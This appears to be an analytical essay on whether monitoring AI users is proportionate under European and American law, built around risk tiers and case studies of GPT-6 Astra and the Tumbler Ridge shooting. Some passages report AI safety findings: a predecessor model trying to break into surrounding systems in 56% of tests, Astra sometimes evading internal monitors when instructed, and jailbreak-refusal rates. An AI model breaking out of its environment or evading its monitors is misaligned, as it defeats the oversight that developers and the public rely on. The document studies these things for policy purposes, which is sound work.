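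The result also depends on the scale chosen. Alexy doubles the value at each step because he thinks rights become disproportionately stronger as an interference deepens. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the danger would score 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the milder law would fail as well. Alexy acknowledges that nobody can measure the seriousness of an interference precisely and that the numbers only illustrate judgments people must defend with reasons. The formula is mainly useful for showing what two people disagree about. If they agree on seriousness but not on reliability, more testing could settle their dispute.

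### The Supervisor's four steps

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) offers lawmakers a method without numbers. EDPS's *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) describe four steps for a measure that has already passed the necessity test:

1. Assess how important the aim is and how far the measure would achieve it.
2. Assess the scope, extent and intensity of the interference.
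3. Compare the benefit with the cost.
4. If the measure fails, add safeguards and repeat both the necessity test and the proportionality test.

In the first step, lawmakers should credit a new measure only with what it adds to existing ones. If instant checks already stop 60% of attacks and storage would raise that to 85%, the benefit of storage is the additional 25 percentage points. The second step includes effects on people whom the measure does not target, such as patients whose doctors paste their records into a prompt, and effects that are minor for each person but significant for society.

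The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in its guidelines that lawmakers can hardly judge proportionality if they know a measure's benefits but not its harms, or the reverse. AI monitoring has this problem. Anthropic has published how long it stores prompts, but not how many attacks it found only because it stored them. A regulator following the guidelines would have to ask for that figure before weighing the benefits of storage against the loss of privacy.

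Some measures can't be made proportionate in the fourth step. When a man sought asylum in Hungary because he was gay, the authorities had a psychologist test his personality to check his claim. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled this out because the tests intruded on the most intimate part of his life and gave only approximate results. The EDPS doubts that any safeguard could have made them proportionate. Its guidelines contain no scale for comparing benefits and harms, so two careful officials could complete all four steps and still disagree about the result.

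### SURVEILLE's scores for usefulness and intrusion

In SURVEILLE, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2012 to 2015, engineers scored each surveillance method's usability from 0 to 10, lawyers scored its intrusion from 0 to 16, and ethicists marked its moral risk green, yellow or red. The more intrusive a method was, the more useful it had to be. The project's *Assessing surveillance technologies* (2015) treats the two highest intrusion scores, 12 and 16, as violations that no benefit can justify.

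Martin Scheinin, who led the project and later co-wrote the critique of the European Court of Human Rights, based the intrusion score on Alexy's formula. According to his *Appendix to Guest Post by Martin Scheinin, EU-Funded Study*, the lawyers rated both the importance of the right in the context and the depth of the intrusion as 1, 2 or 4, then multiplied the two ratings. They multiplied the result by 1/2, 3/4 or 1, depending on how clearly European case law supported their ratings.

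Van Gulijk, Cayford and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Surveillance in the Context of Preventing a Terrorist Act*, applied the method to a fictional EU country that fears a terrorist attack. Its intelligence agency copies all the traffic on an undersea cable, keeping the content for three days and data about the communications for 30. It then searches this material, gradually narrowing its focus to one suspect. Scheinin reported the scores in Just Security's *EU-Funded Study*.

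| Method | Usability (0 to 10) | Intrusion (0 to 16) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all traffic on the cable | 5 | 16 | Impermissible |
| Searching the copied traffic | 5 | 16 | Impermissible |
| Spyware on internet café computers | Low | 16 | Impermissible |
| Analysing the contacts of a small group | 8 | 8 | Highly suspect |
| Opening luggage, following the suspect | High | Very low | Justified |

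Scheinin calls combinations like a usability score of 8 and an intrusion score of 8 the "hard cases" and recommends changing the technology before deciding. Better privacy features both raise the usability score and lower the intrusion score, which favours systems such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Duroy and Scheinin argue that the findings remain highly relevant because mass surveillance still has the same structural limits.

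The scores look more exact than the evidence behind them. The programmes that inspired the scenario were secret, so the researchers relied on leaks and what they called "educated guesswork" about how the technology worked. Only three of the ten usability points concern effectiveness. Cost and privacy features account for three each, and none measures how grave the threat is. A cheap system that caught few attackers could therefore score fairly well, and a system could score 5 whether it would prevent a robbery or a pandemic.

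The reliability multiplier could also understate how seriously AI monitoring interferes with privacy. A monitoring method with the highest ratings for both importance and depth scores 16 if clear case law supports those ratings, but only 8 if the lawyers apply the lowest multiplier. No court has ruled on the monitoring of a frontier model, so even the most intrusive AI monitoring might score 8 and escape the absolute limit. Lawyers could avoid this by relying on rulings about similar practices, such as the *Podchasov* judgment on state access to private messages.

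### When a tiny probability seems to justify anything

Suppose an engineered virus could kill ten million people, and letting an agency search everyone's stored chats (step 7) would reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by one in a million. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of ten lives saved each year. If the virus could kill all eight billion people, a reduction of one in a billion would still save an average of eight a year. Nobody can prove that the true reduction is smaller than that, so a government could use this argument to defend any intrusion. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who gets a man to hand over his wallet with an almost certainly false promise of an astronomically large reward.

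Alexy's formula partly blocks the argument because no harm can score more than 4. With the weakest evidence, even the end of humanity scores 4 × 1/4 = 1, which can only tie with a light intrusion. A later version of the formula, in *Principios formales* (Alexy 2014), rates the reliability of factual and moral assumptions separately. If both were as weak as possible, the multiplier would fall to 1/16, so the end of humanity would score 1/4 and a light intrusion would outweigh it.

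This protection depends on how many steps the scale has. Alexy also describes a finer scale with nine steps, from 1 to 256. On that scale, an extreme disaster with a multiplier of 1/4 scores 64, which ties with the mildest kind of serious intrusion. The protection returns if the reliability scale also has nine steps, since its lowest value is then 1/256. Whoever chooses the scales can therefore decide the case without seeming to, so the answer can't rest on the arithmetic alone.

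One possible answer is to require a minimum standard of evidence, like the German rule that deeply intrusive surveillance requires specific facts about an identifiable danger. The main reason is that nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack to within one in a billion. If an expert's guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, multiplying it by eight billion people makes the error bigger. But if the standard required facts about a particular plot, monitoring might start too late to stop an attack that gives no warning.

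The standard should therefore be the quality of the evidence rather than the size of the risk. Engineers protect nuclear reactors against accidents they expect less than once in 10,000 years of operation, because they can explain how such an accident would happen and what would prevent it. Without waiting for a disaster, an AI provider could similarly test whether the model helps with the hardest steps of an attack, look for evidence that people attempt those steps, and plant simulated attacks to check whether the monitoring detects them. If a provider had no evidence on any of these points, the size of the imagined harm should not make up for that.

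EU law also sets a limit that doesn't depend on balancing, since a measure that destroys the essence of the right fails however many lives are at stake. Alexy's formula has no separate step for this, and Ponomarenko (2023) points out that it places no constraint on the kinds of considerations that go into it. Alexy thinks balancing can itself produce firm limits, because some intrusions are so serious that hardly any reason could outweigh them. But those limits offer little protection if a government can always imagine a bigger disaster. A fixed limit is safer against that argument, though it would probably prevent only the most extreme schemes, such as opening everyone's chats to a security agency. Storage by the provider for 30 days would still need balancing.

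The EDPS also recommends sunset clauses, under which a measure expires unless lawmakers renew it. These limit the damage from a wrong guess and require the government to justify the measure again. They work less well when a danger never visibly passes. A model's dangerous abilities don't fade with time, and an absence of attacks could mean that the monitoring worked or that nobody was planning one, so a time limit helps only if renewal requires new evidence.

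Finally, monitoring can cause great harm. The EDPS compares the loss of privacy to pollution because both affect people who never agreed to them. The harms it lists include discriminatory profiling, political manipulation and a "chilling effect" on speech. In the 2014 case that ended the EU's data retention directive, the Court's adviser warned that even a "vague feeling of surveillance" could affect how freely people express themselves. If monitoring deters someone from asking a model about depression or a banned political party, no report on misuse will record that loss. A vaccine researcher who avoids the model for fear of being wrongly flagged may also delay work that would protect the public from a virus.

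Large archives of chats add an unlikely but very serious danger. A future government could use them to find its opponents, and a thief could use them for blackmail. If a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic counts in favour of monitoring, a similar chance of helping a dictatorship must count against it. The two don't necessarily cancel out, since one may be likelier or worse than the other. The danger is also a reason to prefer monitoring that stores little. An instant check that stores nothing (step 2) creates no archive to steal, and deleting messages after 30 days makes the archive much smaller.

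### Precaution on both sides

The EU's precautionary principle lets authorities act against a danger before scientists have proved it. This could support close monitoring of AI, but only within limits. In a 2000 communication quoted by the EDPS, the European Commission applied the principle where a preliminary scientific assessment gives "reasonable grounds for concern". The Commission also wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate and open to review as new evidence appears.

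An EU court made a similar distinction in Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002). The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it feared that bacteria resistant to the drug could spread to people. The court upheld the ban despite incomplete science, but added that authorities can't rely on a purely hypothetical risk. Applied to AI, this standard would let regulators act on good evidence that a model could assist an attack, even without a known attacker, but not just because nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

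The precautionary principle also applies to the risks of surveillance, according to the EDPS, which suggests that lawmakers choose a tested tool over one whose error rates are still unknown. Precaution therefore can't by itself decide between guarding against a possible attack and guarding against a possible abuse of stored chats, but it can guide the choice of measure. Alexy's second rule requires more certain evidence for more serious interferences. Together, the two principles would justify light monitoring that the provider can easily reverse when there is weak but genuine evidence of a grave danger, along with research into how serious the danger is.

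Mougan and colleagues combine precaution and proportionality in much the same way when they discuss tests of a model's dangerous abilities. They want regulators to use the latest estimate of a model's risk and to consider how confident the evaluators are in it. The precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing the tests until that confidence is adequate. This is easier to accept for tests than for monitoring, because the burden of tests falls mostly on the developer. Further testing lets regulators reduce their uncertainty without reading anyone's messages, so it makes sense to demand it before closer monitoring of users.

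### Can rights and safety be compared at all?

Some critics reject weighing privacy against safety because they think the two have no common measure. Veel recounts in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making* that the American judge Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. In *Proportionality*, the Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis calls proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. In *Total Freedom*, he objects that it assumes a "common metric" for values and leads judges to ask how intense an interference is instead of whether it is wrong.

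Alexy replies that judges compare the constitutional importance of privacy and safety, rather than comparing the two directly, in the same way that the Court could compare an insult with an award of damages. People may disagree about that importance, but they can give reasons and criticise each other's. The legal scholar Kai Möller, in *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, defends a looser idea of balancing. He thinks balancing privacy and security means making a moral argument about how much of each to protect, which requires no common unit.

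These replies are convincing for clear cases. Almost anyone can see that reading millions of private chats to catch a few spammers is wrong, without a unit to measure it. They are less convincing for close cases, where the formula looks more precise than the judgments behind it. A court that found a "tie" between 30-day storage and a plausible biological attack would be admitting that it could not tell which mattered more. It could reasonably leave the decision to an elected legislature for that reason, and the number 1 would not strengthen the case for doing so.

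Francisco Urbina, another critic, would abandon proportionality. According to the review *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, he wants courts to define rights narrowly and then treat them as absolute. Such a right might forbid the state from searching the chats of anyone it does not suspect of a crime. That would defeat the argument from tiny probabilities, because judges would not have to multiply a harm's probability by its severity.

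Mathews (2021) finds Urbina's case against proportionality unconvincing, but thinks it helps clarify where the two sides disagree. Applying the narrow right to AI would require somebody to decide what it covers. If it covers automated checks, providers might have to ignore serious misuse that they could detect with hardly any intrusion. If it doesn't, the state may check everyone's messages as often as it likes. To draw the line sensibly, lawmakers would still have to balance how much each kind of monitoring reveals against how much danger it prevents, though they would do so once, in advance, instead of in every case.

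## Which monitoring could be justified at which level of assessed risk?

Lawmakers could decide in advance what is proportionate by matching each form of monitoring to a level of risk, much as EU case law does for telephone data. No court has approved such a scheme for AI. The table below is inferred from rulings on intelligence agencies, police forces, telephone companies and employers, and judges could reasonably place some entries differently.

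### Four levels of assessed risk

Each level describes what testers know about one model and one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

1. No severe risk found. Testers have looked for the dangerous ability, and the model clearly lacks it.
2. Severe risk cannot be ruled out. Test results give real grounds for concern but don't settle the matter. It is not enough that nobody has proved the model safe, because EU courts don't accept a purely hypothetical risk as a reason for precaution.
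3. A capability threshold is reached. The model has a dangerous ability that its developer or a regulator defined beforehand.
4. The highest threshold is reached, or serious harm is under way. Either the model has the most dangerous ability on the scale, or somebody is already using a model to do grave damage.

GPT-6 Astra went from the second level to the fourth in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out its highest cyber rating, "Critical", for the unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests.

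A model can have different assessed risk levels for different dangers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, Astra scored below the company's provisional thresholds on all four current tests for the most dangerous biological abilities. Its cyber rating therefore can't justify closer checks on people who ask about biological viruses. Two versions of one model can also have different risk levels if refusals or access limits keep the dangerous ability from the public.

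Developers and regulators already use similar scales. Microsoft rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, according to METR. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### Matching the steps to the levels

| Assessed risk level | Justifiable for every user | Justifiable only with signs of misuse by a particular user | Not justifiable |
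|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No severe risk found | Usage counts (step 1) and instant checks (step 2) | Storing and reading flagged exchanges (steps 4 and 5); reporting a specific threat to someone's life (step 7) | Storing everyone's exchanges to prevent catastrophes |
| 2. Severe risk cannot be ruled out | Steps 1 and 2; analysis under the customer's keys (step 3) for a limited time while testing continues | As at level 1, with longer storage for the flagged account | Provider storage of everyone's exchanges (step 4) |
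| 3. A capability threshold is reached | Steps 1 to 3; provider storage for a short, fixed period if step 3 is unavailable or clearly catches less | Human review (step 5), identity linked to logs (step 6), reports of specific serious threats (step 7) | Human reading of unflagged exchanges; names attached to everyone's logs |
| 4. The highest threshold is reached, or serious harm is under way | As at level 3; identity checks for people who request restricted abilities | Steps 5 to 7 on weaker signs than at level 3; preserving the exchanges of accounts linked to an attack | An agency's direct access to everyone's exchanges |

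An entry in the last column also applies at every lower level. At all levels, the provider would have to tell users what monitoring it does, use the data only against the danger that justified collecting them, delete the data on schedule, and let people challenge decisions made against them.

Step 3 appears at the second level because it is probably a moderate intrusion and the danger is plausible. That combination is a tie under Alexy's formula, so the case for step 3 is weak enough that it needs a time limit. Provider storage appears at the third level mainly because consumers usually have no cloud storage or encryption keys of their own. For a bank that can use step 3, the necessity test would rule out provider storage unless tests showed that provider storage caught more attackers.

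Direct access by a security agency remains unjustifiable even at the fourth level because of the *Podchasov* judgment on Russia's access to private messages. The judgment's wording may allow such access with better safeguards, but the table would be of little use if a government could avoid its strictest limit by improving its safeguards only on paper.

The table assumes that a provider monitors its own service and must comply with EU data protection law. A European state would find it harder to justify ordering the monitoring. EU case law allows automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only when there is a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security, which a state could hardly show at the first two levels. At the third, it would need both the model's rating and evidence that people were trying to use the ability.

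The table is a weaker guide in the United States, because the Constitution doesn't restrict private monitoring and a search can be reasonable without being the least intrusive option. American law matches the table most closely on police access. If courts extend the *Chatrie* ruling to chats, police will need probable cause to read a particular user's chats.

### Why a model's rating is not evidence against its users

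When a model crosses a threshold, its users are the same people as the day before. Suppose a service has ten million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a more dangerous model attracts ten more attackers. The chance that any given user is an attacker rises from one in a million to about two in a million. That increase is a good reason to improve the automated checks run on everyone, but it doesn't justify having a stranger read a particular person's messages.

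German law makes this distinction most clearly. Under the 2023 ruling on police software, a serious interference requires both a particularly weighty interest and an identifiable danger to it, while a less serious one requires only one of the two. A "Critical" rating shows that a weighty interest is at stake but not that anyone in particular endangers it, so on this reasoning it can support only less serious monitoring.

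The European Court of Human Rights has taken a similar approach. In *Big Brother Watch*, it accepted searches of the communications of people who were not under suspicion. But both there and in the Hungarian case about integrity tests, it set stricter requirements for officials to single out an individual.

The EU Court of Justice's 2020 ruling on data retention is more favourable to general measures, since the court accepted that a grave enough threat to national security justifies treating every user as connected to it. But the ruling concerned data about communications, not their content, so it doesn't follow that officials may read what everyone wrote.

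Signs of misuse can include a flag that a second check has confirmed, repeated attempts to get around a refusal, payment details shared with a banned account, or a credible tip from outside. A person's profession, nationality, interest in virology or preference for encryption is not a sign of misuse. OpenAI restricts access in countries it considers high-risk. This may be a reasonable way to decide who gets a dangerous tool, but living in such a country is not evidence of misuse.

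Identity checks for restricted abilities are an exception. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals must verify their identity before they can use Astra for advanced defensive work. They have done nothing suspicious, but they have asked for an ability that the company withholds from everyone else, so they are far more closely connected to the danger than ordinary users are. Pharmacies similarly record who collects strong opioids but not who buys plasters. This would become unfair if a provider restricted so much of a model that people had to identify themselves for everyday work.

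### What if one missed user could kill thousands?

One objection to waiting for a sign of misuse is that the first sign may be the attack itself. If one person could use a model to release a deadly virus, a rule that protects everyone's messages, including that person's, could lead to thousands of deaths. On this view, extreme danger should be reason enough to let people read any exchange, flagged or not.

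Reading more conversations would hardly help, though. In the illustrative service with 100 million conversations a day, ten of them grave misuse, the two automated checks miss about four dangerous conversations a week. If the provider also had people read a random 1% of all conversations, at ten minutes each, it would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. They would find one of the missed conversations roughly every five and a half months, after reading some 170 million others.

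A flag greatly raises those odds, even when most flags are wrong. In the same example, a conversation that has failed both checks has about a one-in-107 chance of being grave misuse, compared with one in ten million for a conversation picked at random. That chance may justify a reviewer opening the conversation for a suspected plan to kill thousands, but would not for a suspected spam campaign. A reviewer can therefore act on a weaker sign when the possible harm is greater, as the fourth row of the table allows, but still needs some sign. German law leaves some room for this, because officers may act before they know exactly how an attack would unfold, as long as specific facts point to the people involved.

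A provider may also have more than one chance to notice misuse. OpenAI says it worries less about a single dangerous answer on biology because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages. If this hypothesis is right, someone who escapes notice once will probably have to ask again.

The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. One of OpenAI's two definitions of "Critical" covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal, so an attacker might need just one successful request. But a human reviewer would probably be too late to stop such an attack, while software can act in time. When OpenAI's classifiers detect a dangerous pattern in Astra's internal activity, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it.

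The objection is more persuasive as an argument for storage. After an attack, a provider that kept nothing can't find the person responsible or recognise the method next time. This is one reason to allow steps 3 and 4 for everyone at the higher levels. Having people read unflagged exchanges could also be justified if simulated attacks revealed a type of misuse that people recognised and software consistently missed. Even then, reading a small sample without names would be easier to justify than a general power to read.

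Some attackers will still get through. If the remaining danger is unacceptable, the provider can withhold the ability from the public. Lawful users then lose a useful tool, but unlike human review, withholding the ability works against an attacker whose messages look harmless.

### How the developers' own thresholds compare

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correspond only roughly to the four levels.

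| Assessed risk level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below "High" | No threshold reached | No tracked or critical level reached |
| 2 | "High" or "Critical" not ruled out | No named stage | An "alert threshold", a warning that the model may soon reach a critical level |
| 3 | "High": significantly increases existing risks of severe harm | A threshold in the company's policy, or designation as a covered model | A tracked capability level, for some dangers |
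| 4 | "Critical": creates a new kind of threat | A separate threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | A critical capability level |

OpenAI's treatment of Astra mostly fits the distinction between models and users. Software scans all conversations in two stages, first for topic and then for danger. If an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI may carry out a deeper automated review and, in some cases, have a person review the account. It can also make the model refuse more requests from that account, restrict the account's access or ban it.

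OpenAI is looser than the table in letting approved customers keep zero data retention even for a model at its highest rating, whereas the table would permit step 3 for all of them. Its default 30-day storage for other API customers is stricter than the table, because it applies regardless of the danger, even to models that no tester considers capable of severe harm. OpenAI would have to justify that storage as a response to more ordinary abuse, such as fraud, and explain why instant checks are not enough.

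Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is harder to connect to a defined danger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for AI that automates research. None concerns cyberattacks, although Anthropic gave cyber espionage and extortion as reasons for the storage rule. The rule depends instead on a separate designation for models that are "a substantial step up from prior generations". That designation compares a model with older ones but sets no minimum level of danger.

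The 30-day rule is therefore stricter than the table, both because it covers every user without a threshold that outsiders can check and because it began before Anthropic offered step 3. The temporary exemption for eligible business customers is looser than the table, which would allow at least step 3 for them. By April 2026, two months before the rule began, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A regulator applying the necessity test would want to read that report.

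Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists monitoring among its safeguards, but the company may wait until a model reaches a given level before choosing specific measures. Google also reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if equally capable models are publicly available with few safeguards. This fits the suitability test, since monitoring achieves less when attackers can easily switch to another model. But a developer could also use a competitor's weak safeguards as an excuse to do less.

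Anthropic wants the governance of AI risks to be "proportional", and Google DeepMind (2025) said its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". Both mainly mean that greater dangers call for stronger safeguards, though Google also mentions "balancing safety with innovation". A court would also consider the effect on people whose messages a safeguard exposes, and it could find that even a measure well matched to the danger burdens those people too much.

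Developers also largely rate their own models. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes Anthropic's public risk reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A company has a reason to rate its model as dangerous if it wants to store more data, and as less dangerous if it wants to avoid expensive safeguards. A provider should therefore need outside approval before its own rating can move it up the table.

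### An ordinary chat assistant

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant on a small model that has passed every test for dangerous abilities. People use it to write letters, practise French and ask about rashes. The model is at the first level, so the company may count usage and run instant checks on everyone. It may also store conversations for users who want to find them again, but under the GDPR it can't simply use that history as an archive for its safety team.

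A model with a low risk rating can still have dangerous users. If someone describes a plan to kill a former partner and gives a date and an address, the danger comes from that person and doesn't depend on whether the model can design a virus. With facts this specific, a reviewer could read the conversation and the company could report it to the police, just as it could with a much more capable model.

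The difficult cases are those in which people reveal their intentions gradually. OpenAI notes that in high-risk conversations about self-harm and violence, often no single message makes the danger clear. It therefore uses a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signals from several conversations. Applying such a system to everyone goes beyond instant checks, and under the table, catastrophic risk would not justify it at the first level.

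Protecting life could still justify a narrow version of this monitoring. The company might start keeping signals only after a conversation raised a serious concern, store a short note instead of the full text, and delete the note if nothing further happened. This would miss some people whose first few messages looked harmless, but it would avoid creating a lasting record of millions of other people's worst moods.

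### GPT-6 Astra

Astra reached the fourth level because of what it can do. In one test, OpenAI told it to break into a widely used web browser without expert help. It found several unknown flaws and had a working attack after 29 hours. When that version of the browser turned out to lack some protections, Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

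For the public version, it also matters how reliably the model refuses. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one request past Astra. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI runs further checks behind these refusals. The calculation still supports step 3 for every user, because a system can detect repeated attempts only if it links them.

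The rating would not justify a person reading an unflagged exchange, and some flags should not be enough either. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a flag reflects only the length of a task, another automated check should come before human review. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse more and lets its monitoring consider a wider context. This escalation fits the table, as long as the assessment is based on the account's activity.

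Linking exchanges to a verified name is often unnecessary too. Companies that build services on Astra can attach a safety identifier to each user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one user without blocking the whole service. The identifier could presumably be a code that only the company running the service can connect to a name, so OpenAI would need to ask for the name only if the case became serious enough.

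OpenAI concluded before the release that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Monitoring is one of those safeguards, so the low remaining risk may depend on it. This weakens a customer's argument that the remaining risk is too small to justify monitoring. A proportionality test should compare the risk with a particular monitoring step to the risk without it. OpenAI kept zero data retention available and still considered the release safe enough, which makes it harder to argue that every customer's text must be stored.

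If somebody used Astra to shut down a hospital, the second part of level 4 would apply. The provider could preserve conversations from accounts that shared the attacker's payment details or methods, have people review them, and report what they found. This resembles the "quick freeze" that EU law allows for telephone data. Reviewers would still not be allowed to read other customers' conversations unless new evidence connected them to the attack.

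### A model used only inside its developer's company

Before its release, only OpenAI used Astra. After the August announcement, OpenAI monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing, and paused activities that didn't meet its new security rules. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could call in people to stop its work. Monitoring millions of customers this way at the second risk level would have gone well beyond what the table supports.

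This monitoring is much easier to justify inside the company. It exposes few people's private lives, and the evidence of danger concerns the model being monitored, whereas a rating gives no information about a particular customer. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests that imitated the setting of the Hugging Face break-in. Astra never did so, but OpenAI found that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. Full logs and human review are therefore reasonable even before a developer knows whether its model has reached a threshold.

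Google's framework requires less than this. For models that people could misuse, Google requires safeguards only when it releases the model to outsiders. For models that could automate AI research or act against their developer's wishes, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use. Privacy law gives Google little reason to stop there, since monitoring its own experiments more closely would affect the privacy of few outsiders.

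Monitoring can intrude on the privacy of the developer's staff. Anthropic plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems". An employee who steals a model could do enormous damage, so the monitoring has a strong aim. But once the company uses the logs to judge employees, the *Bărbulescu* factors are the natural test. Staff should know about the logs, and the company should have a specific reason before a manager reads one person's activity.

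Logs this complete could also expose people who report wrongdoing. Anthropic lets its employees report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, but someone who can search all the logs may be able to identify a reporter by checking who opened the relevant files the day before the complaint. The company could limit that risk by keeping the reporting channel out of the logs and by barring anyone named in a complaint from searching them.

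Internal monitoring can also affect customers' privacy. OpenAI bases some of its safety tests on real conversations, and an internal agent might process support requests or customers' files. In those cases, the developer should remove personal details before the material enters a log that many employees can search. If it can't, customers whose details remain in the log should have the same protection as when they use the released model.

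## Who should approve a step up in monitoring, and when must it step back down?

A provider that rates its own model also decides how closely to monitor its users. European courts require independent approval and review of state surveillance because people can't challenge surveillance they don't know about. They also require stronger safeguards for deeper intrusions. Those rulings bind only states, but a national court following *Bărbulescu* would also ask a private company what safeguards it had.

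### Who could give approval?

In Prokuratuur (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Estonian public prosecutors were not independent enough to approve police access to telephone data. Estonian law required them to act impartially, but they also directed the investigation and might later argue the case in court. A provider's safety team is in a similar position, because it assesses the danger, designs the monitoring and takes the blame for any attack it misses. Its risk assessment is useful as evidence that somebody else can test, like the sworn statement a police officer gives to a judge who decides on a warrant.

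In the EU, a privacy regulator could approve a step up in monitoring. Under the GDPR, a company must assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, and must consult the regulator if the risk would stay high despite its precautions. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, can take six more, and can forbid the plan. However, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, and eight weeks is a long wait when a model like GPT-6 Astra can move up two risk levels in less than four weeks. Few privacy regulators can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

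Britain combines legal and technical expertise to oversee its intelligence agencies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, judicial commissioners must approve interception warrants, and a panel of technologists advises them. IPCO (2025), the commissioners' office, published the panel's questions for judging whether an AI tool is proportionate at every stage from the first idea to the use of the results. The panel wrote them for tools like those the agencies use, but its questions about sensitive data, human inspection and access to results would also suit the monitoring of AI users.

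The independent body could approve the general step, such as moving all users from step 3 to step 4. No commissioner could rule on each of the 1,000 or so conversations that reach human reviewers each day in the earlier example, so a second employee could confirm the reason before a reviewer opens a particular chat. *Big Brother Watch* accepted internal approval of this kind for searches about a named person, provided it was separate and objective. In an emergency, the provider could act at once and seek approval within days.

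### What providers have and what they lack

The table compares the safeguards with the two companies' published rules and practices in late 2026.

| Safeguard | What Anthropic and OpenAI have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Each company acts on its own rating or designation | Approval by an outsider |
| Stated purpose | Both name safety or the prevention of abuse | A limit that the company can't change by itself |
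| Access log | Anthropic's reviewers can't alter the record of their access | An outsider who checks the log |
| Deletion date | Usually 30 days for business API data, longer after a flag | Early deletion once a reviewer clears the user |
| Notice | General terms that describe the monitoring | Notice to the person whose chat someone opened |
| Appeal | A request to the company to reopen a closed account | An independent decision |
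| Outside audit | Outsiders test the models | Regular outside checks on whom the monitoring exposes |

Anthropic comes closest to individual notice with an option for eligible organisations, which it says can add "access transparency audit logs" to its standard protections. These logs would help a bank find out about a review, but not necessarily the employee who wrote the prompt, and consumers can't get them. Without notice, an appeal is of little use to someone whose conversation a reviewer read and dismissed. A provider could tell such people afterwards, and delay the notice where it would help an attacker.

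An outside auditor also needs the legal power to see documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner first asked OpenAI in February 2026 about its policies and its exchanges with a mass shooter. The company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. OpenAI challenged the order in court the following month (CityNews, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The company is entitled to do so, but eight months after the first request, the commissioner still didn't have the disputed documents. An auditor with access only at the provider's invitation would have less leverage than the commissioner.

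### Tumbler Ridge

A report to the police (step 7) is the most serious action a provider ordinarily takes over a conversation. The provider can delete its own copy of a chat or reopen an account, but it can't take back what it has told the police, who may visit, search or arrest the user. The argument for reporting earlier is based largely on one attack.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account, which reportedly contained scenarios of gun violence. Reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report her, because OpenAI required "an imminent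 and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a police report (quoted in Seek Your Sounds), and they had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's new policy (O'Leary, 2026). Mental health and behavioural experts now help with hard cases, and a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to report a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun to change its policy before the attack. It does not mention any review of accounts closed under the old criteria, though such a review might have been the last chance to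 catch this one.

The ban didn't stop the attacker from using ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, although it had a system for detecting banned users who return. In November, a media report alleged that ChatGPT had given her advice on assembling and using accessories for 3D-printed weapons (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that is true, reliable refusals and better detection of returning users might have helped without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

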